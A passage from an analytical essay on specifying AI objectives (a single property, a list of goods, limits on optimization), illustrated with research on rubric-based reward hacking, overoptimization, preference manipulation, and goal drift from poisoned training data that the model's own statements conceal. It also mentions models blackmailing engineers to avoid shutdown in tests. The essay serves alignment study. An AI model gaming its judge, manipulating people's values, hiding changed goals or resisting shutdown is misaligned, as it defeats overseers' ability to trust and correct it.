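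They avoided the problem in another chatbot by adding an equal number of human judgements about which answers were more helpful. That chatbot was about as helpful as an ordinary Constitutional AI chatbot and nearly as harmless. This added a second good to the score alongside the single broad principle, which is a step towards a list of goods.

A broad principle also leaves a lot for the model to interpret. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) highlights a point from Kundu and colleagues that the model takes the meaning of "good for humanity" from its training data, so it may favour views that are common there, in a way that is hard to detect before people start using the system. *Self-CTRL* (2026), on training models to explain their own behaviour consistently, expects judges to disagree more about a vague rule, such as being good and respectful, than about a precise one. Hugh would have the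 same problem with "fulfils human nature", probably a worse one, since philosophers disagree about what that means.

So at best, the property alone keeps the objective from leaving out goods, and only if it covers every good and the agent interprets it as Hugh does. The agent can still mass-produce tissue, change people's nature, and treat any loss as offset by more of the property.

### The list alone

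Nora's list closely resembles what AI researchers call a rubric. For a medical question, a rubric might give credit for naming the likely cause, mentioning a warning sign and advising the person to see a doctor. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), each criterion has a weight, and the reward is the weight of the criteria that the answer meets divided by the total weight. If the weights are 5, 3 and 2, an answer that meets the first two criteria gets 0.8. Meeting a criterion twice earns nothing extra, so a rubric is less open to full substitution than a plain sum. But a system can still give up a criterion of weight 3 to meet one of weight 5.

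In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions, each with a rubric. A judge model scored each answer against its rubric. To test whether high scores meant good answers, they had three stronger models that were not used in training compare the trained model with the original.

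In the medical run with an accurate judge, the three models preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4 per cent when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher than the original's for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance, 2.91 lower for conciseness and 1.02 lower for overall quality.

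The likely reason is that about 90 per cent of the weight in the rubrics went to things an answer should contain, and under 9 per cent to things it should avoid, such as errors. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that this evidence is only a correlation, and their reference judges are models too. The explanation is still plausible, because it is much easier to list what a good answer contains than all the ways an answer can mislead. Fletcher's list is lopsided in the same way, with goods but no ills. The chatbot's answers lost their brevity because the score didn't reward it, just as Nora's agent gave up music because its score didn't reward keeping it.

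A list of criteria also needs a judge to check it. When Mahmoud and colleagues used a weaker judge, the training reward kept rising while the scores from the reference models levelled off. Of the criteria that the judge newly credited in medicine, the share that all three reference models rejected rose from 39 to 65 per cent during training. With the better judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) plant known biases in a judge to see when a model in training starts to exploit them.

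Nora would have similar problems with friendship. If her agent's score depends on a friendship detector, the agent will look for whatever the detector classifies as friendship, which may include two chatbots exchanging birthday greetings.

A list can also leave conflicts unresolved. The specifications that developers publish for their chatbots' behavior contain many separate principles. In *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 queries that force a choice between such principles. Chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI prioritized the principles differently, and the researchers found thousands of contradictions or ambiguities in the specifications. A chatbot still has to answer, just as a maximizer has to choose something when Nora gives it a list without a formula.

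### Listed goods that have the property

Hugh might require both, so that a thing counts only if it is on the list and has the property. His scrap of tissue then scores nothing because it is not on the list. A vast stamp collection also scores nothing if it fulfils nobody's nature, even though building it was an achievement. Requiring both rules out more easily made products than the list or the property would alone.

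It also loses more goods. The agent neglects music, which has the property but is not on the list. It neglects loyal friendships that never developed anyone's capacities, since these may lack the property even though friendship is on the list.

Mahmoud and colleagues found that criteria with two requirements are hard to enforce. They had a model sort 53,447 cases in which a judge had wrongly given credit. In the largest group, 32.9 per cent of cases, the judge accepted an answer that met only one of a criterion's two requirements, although its instructions said to give credit only if an answer met every part. The weaker judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the stronger one, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same.

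In Hugh's case, the judge's mistake would be to credit tissue with the property although it contains no friendship. Suppose credited tissue is worth 10 points a unit, and the judge credits it by mistake one time in twenty. Its expected value is then 0.5 points a unit. As in the earlier example of Hugh's tissue, an agent with 100 units puts 62 of them into making it. To keep the agent from making any tissue, the judge would have to be wrong less than about 3 per cent of the time. For an agent with 10,000 units, the limit is about 0.3 per cent.

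These figures assume that the judge's mistakes are random, which is optimistic, because an agent that can try many kinds of tissue will choose the kind that fools the judge most often.

### The list as evidence about the property

Hugh could admit that he does not know exactly what fulfils human nature. He would give the agent friendship, knowledge and pleasure as examples, and let it weigh several hypotheses about what else might fulfil it. As we saw, uncertainty alone may not stop an agent from spending most of its resources on tissue, so Hugh also has to tell the agent what to do when the hypotheses disagree.

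A cautious rule is to score each outcome by the least favourable hypothesis. If one hypothesis gives tissue 10 points a unit and another gives it nothing, tissue adds nothing to the score, and the agent spends all its resources on the goods on the list. The rule blocks this exploit, but it blocks a new good such as music just as effectively if even one hypothesis denies that music is good.

AI researchers use milder forms of this idea. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, report earlier findings that adjusting a score pessimistically or combining several reward models can reduce the damage from optimizing a flawed score too far. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a version in which trainers leave out a random subset of a rubric's criteria at every step, so that the system never trains on the same rubric twice.

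Combining several models helps only where they disagree. If all of them overrate long answers, their average and their lowest score will too. Hypotheses about human nature that all come from the same philosophers' intuitions may likewise share mistakes.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, propose a rule that may suit Hugh better. They call a policy *unambiguously desirable* if every standard under consideration ranks it at least as high as doing nothing. Among these policies, they look for one that no change would improve by one standard without making it worse by another. They devised the rule for people whose standards may change, but we can also apply it to rival hypotheses about what is good.

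Suppose again that people spend 25 units each on knowledge, friendship, pleasure and music, and that the agent doesn't know whether music counts. If it does, the present situation is worth 70, and the rule forbids the agent to go below that. The agent could still cut music from 25 units to about 7, because dividing the other 93 units more efficiently would make up for the loss. So although the rule doesn't prevent this cut, it guarantees that people end up no worse off, whichever hypothesis is true.

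Now suppose the hypotheses agree about all four goods and only tissue is in doubt. The agent needs about 91 units to keep the four goods at 70, and the rule allows it to spend the other 9 on tissue. If the agent later finds 9,900 more units that people would not have had without it, the minimum is still 70, so it could spend nearly all of the new units on tissue. The rule can also be too strict. Carroll and colleagues note that when the standards disagree sharply, doing nothing may be the only policy that satisfies the rule.

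An agent that learns what is good from what people value has yet another option, which is to change what they value.

### People's present standard

Carroll and colleagues studied this problem with small imaginary cases and proofs, not with trained systems. In one case, an AI can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who doesn't want to see them. The first one scores −100 by his present standard, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each further one scores 100 by his new standard. If the AI scores every step by the standard Bob has at that step, converting him raises its total score when it plans at least three steps ahead.

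They also prove a general result for cases with two possible standards, where the AI can move the person from one to the other but not back. If the person's average score after the change would be higher than the best average without it, an AI that plans far enough ahead will make the change.

Hugh's remedy was to judge every outcome by human nature as it is now. This works for Bob, since by his original standard the AI should leave him alone. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI arrives, then under a fixed standard the AI should keep him one, and convert him again if he loses interest. Carroll and colleagues call this *lock-in*. They also imagine a therapy chatbot trained on what its user Charlie endorses at the start. If he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot will encourage them, even if he would have come to question them on his own.

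A fixed standard also doesn't guarantee that the agent will leave people as they are. In a case adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, and his AI assistant can motivate him to become one. By his present standard, it should. But once he is a poet he will dislike it, losing 10 points a step by his new standard, and the assistant, still using his original standard, will keep encouraging him.

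A fixed standard removes one reason to change people, which is to make them easier to satisfy. But the agent may still change them while pursuing something the standard favours. Hugh's agent, for example, might raise everyone to fulfil human nature as it is now, and produce people who find that life unbearable.

One way to let the standard change over time is to judge outcomes by the standards people would have come to have without the AI, which is one of the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare. This allows later generations to flourish in new ways, which Hugh's version does not. But it gives the AI no credit for helping people become wiser than they would otherwise have been, and it requires someone to work out what would have happened if the AI had done nothing. A stricter objective permits only actions that leave the development of people's standards exactly as it would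 have been. In most of the examples, the only such action is to do nothing. This objective would also rule out changing people's standards on purpose, as teachers and therapists do, which would be a pity.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either encourage unwelcome influence or are too cautious to be practical. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences count. That is a good point about ordinary helpers, who mostly stay close to familiar cases, but it is less reassuring about a maximizer, which may choose exactly the outcomes we have no settled views about.

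### A limit on effort

Any of these objectives may be slightly wrong, so Hugh could also stop the agent from pursuing its objective too hard. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens without a limit. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a model with 6 billion parameters as the true standard instead. This model picked the better answer in 100,000 pairs, and smaller models learned from most of these choices to predict its preferences. The researchers then optimized answers to score well with a smaller model (the proxy) and checked how the large one scored them.

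One way to optimize is to generate *n* answers and keep the one that the proxy scores highest. Let *d* measure how far this moves the chatbot's answers from those it would otherwise give. (Technically, *d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions of answers.) Gao and colleagues found that the true score changes by

*d*(α − β*d*),

where α and β are numbers that depend on the proxy. The true score rises at first, peaks at *d* = α/2β, and is back where it started at twice that distance. Beyond that point, the answers are worse than if nobody had optimized anything. Gao and colleagues chose the formula with data for *n* up to 1,000 and then checked its predictions for *n* up to 60,000. With reinforcement learning, the formula was slightly different, but the true score again rose and then fell. Proxies with more parameters or more data reached higher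 peaks.

The researchers also tried penalizing the model for moving too far from its original answers. This worked much like stopping early, and at a given distance the true score was no higher than without the penalty, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings. If this result holds, a limit can keep an agent from going past the peak in the true score, but it does not improve the objective.

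How far a model can be optimized against a score before it goes too far depends on the evidence behind the score. Aouad and colleagues argue that the best achievable gain is roughly proportional to the square root of the permitted divergence or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons behind the proxy, whichever is smaller. This fitted well in tests with up to 300,000 comparisons and a 70-billion-parameter model as the true standard. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm, so it justifies only about twice the divergence and gives about 1.4 times the gain.

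This is discouraging for Hugh, whose evidence is a set of judgements about a fairly small number of cases. His position is probably worse than the formula suggests, because the comparisons in these experiments concern the same sort of answers that the system later chooses between, whereas people's judgements about ordinary friendships were never meant to cover lamp-turners.

Limiting the agent's resources shows the difficulty more directly. In the music example, the tissue yielded 0.05 points a unit, and Hugh's agent made none until it had more than 5,400 units. A limit at that level would make his property objective harmless. But if the tissue yielded 0.5 points a unit, the agent would start making it once it had more than 54 units. To choose a limit, Hugh has to know how many points a unit the best exploit yields, and if he knew that, he could probably exclude it. The 5,400-unit limit also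 gives up more than nine-tenths of the value that a million units could bring.

In experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, the judge's own score didn't show when to stop training. With the weaker judge, the score rose until training ended, while results on HealthBench, an independent medical test, peaked after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of the gain by step 450. The researchers found a better sign by comparing how likely the model was to give certain answers with and without the rubric. When the gap between the two stopped shrinking, the answers had roughly stopped improving.

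A sign like this is useful when quality declines gradually over hundreds of steps, but a powerful agent might do great damage in one. Gao and colleagues point out that a small, well-aimed change to a model can alter its behaviour substantially while barely increasing the distance. Making an agent plan less far ahead is not reliably safer either. Carroll and colleagues describe a system that recommends clickbait if it looks one step ahead, because people click on it, but avoids clickbait if it looks further ahead and accounts for the trust it would lose.

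### Learning one property from a list

An agent that learns its goal from examples may end up pursuing a single property even if Nora writes down only a list of goods. Suppose her trainers reward it whenever it promotes friendship, knowledge or pleasure. It might learn to value all three, or it might learn to value something the examples share, such as people saying they are glad. Both goals earn the same rewards in training, so the rewards do not determine which one the agent learns.

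Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, created an ambiguity of this kind on purpose. They first trained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter with seven rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximize profit. They then trained each model to choose ships for trade routes, using 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same ship. When the two conflicted in later tests, the charter group followed the charter 90 per cent of the time, and the profit group favoured profit 92 per cent of the time. So two systems can learn different goals from the same examples, depending on what they learned before.

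When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, with ones that favoured profit, the model's rate of following the charter fell from 90 to 13 per cent. In conversation, the model still endorsed the charter about as often as before, so its trainers could not have discovered the change by asking it.

The result most worrying for Nora comes from reinforcement learning on the ambiguous cases. Models that answered without reasoning first came to prefer profit by a small majority, whether or not they had learned about the charter. They may have settled on profit because it is a simpler goal, a single quantity rather than a list of rules like the charter. But profit may also just have been easier to work out from the information about the ships, and models that reasoned first kept more of their inclination to follow the charter.

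Another of their experiments suggests that models do not easily learn what unites a list of rules. The researchers gave models examples of following five of the seven rules. Earlier training on the whole charter raised obedience to the other two from 19 to 53 per cent in the larger model and from 26 to 37 per cent in a smaller one. If the models had learned one idea behind all seven rules, we might expect them to follow the other two more reliably.

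Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, came closest to testing a list with a unifying explanation. They trained an open model with 20 billion parameters on a constitution of five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favour America, and prefer certain cheeses. The model did not have these preferences about America or cheese beforehand, so it is easy to see whether the training worked. One of the constitution's three versions gave no reasons for the rules. Another said only that they were binding because the constitution assigned them. The third derived the other four rules from favouring America, explaining, for example, that America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust in American AI.

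The models learned the explanations along with the rules. The model with the derived rules cited benefits to America when asked about its choices. The researchers then rewarded the models for breaking the rules, in one case by answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. The original model's rate of harmful answers rose from 8 to 82 per cent in 60 training steps. The models with constitutions reached 60 per cent by then, and roughly caught up with the original model after 120 steps.

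The version of the constitution a model had learned made little difference. About 92 per cent of these models' harmful answers followed reasoning that the rules did not apply, for example because a shiv is "just a small weapon", compared with 34 per cent of the original model's harmful answers.

The three versions also differed little on other tests of misalignment and honesty, so deriving every rule from one value did not obviously turn that value into the model's only goal. A more direct test would check whether the model breaks the other four rules when that helps America. The explanation also differs importantly from Hugh's, because it makes avoiding harm a means to America's success, whereas Hugh thinks having friends is part of fulfilling our nature, not a means to it.

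Other researchers are more hopeful about reasons. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) starts from earlier tests in which AI models in fictional dilemmas took harmful actions, such as blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's shorter account of the work, *Teaching Claude why*, concludes that, in improving the training data, "the reasons matter more than the actions". Khursheed and colleagues also report a study by Li and others in which models that learned the values behind their rules were less likely to reinterpret the rules to excuse breaking them. These findings may be compatible, since reasons could help a system apply rules in new situations but fail to protect the rules from later training that rewards breaking them.

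*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) describes training a model on one value at a time and measuring how this shifts its adherence to many others. Nora could adapt this method to her list of goods, and the important measurements would be of the goods she left out and the exploits she fears. If training on friendship and knowledge also made a model favour music, but not tissue, the model would have learned something better than her list. If the training made it favour both, Nora would have Hugh's problem even though she never accepted his theory.
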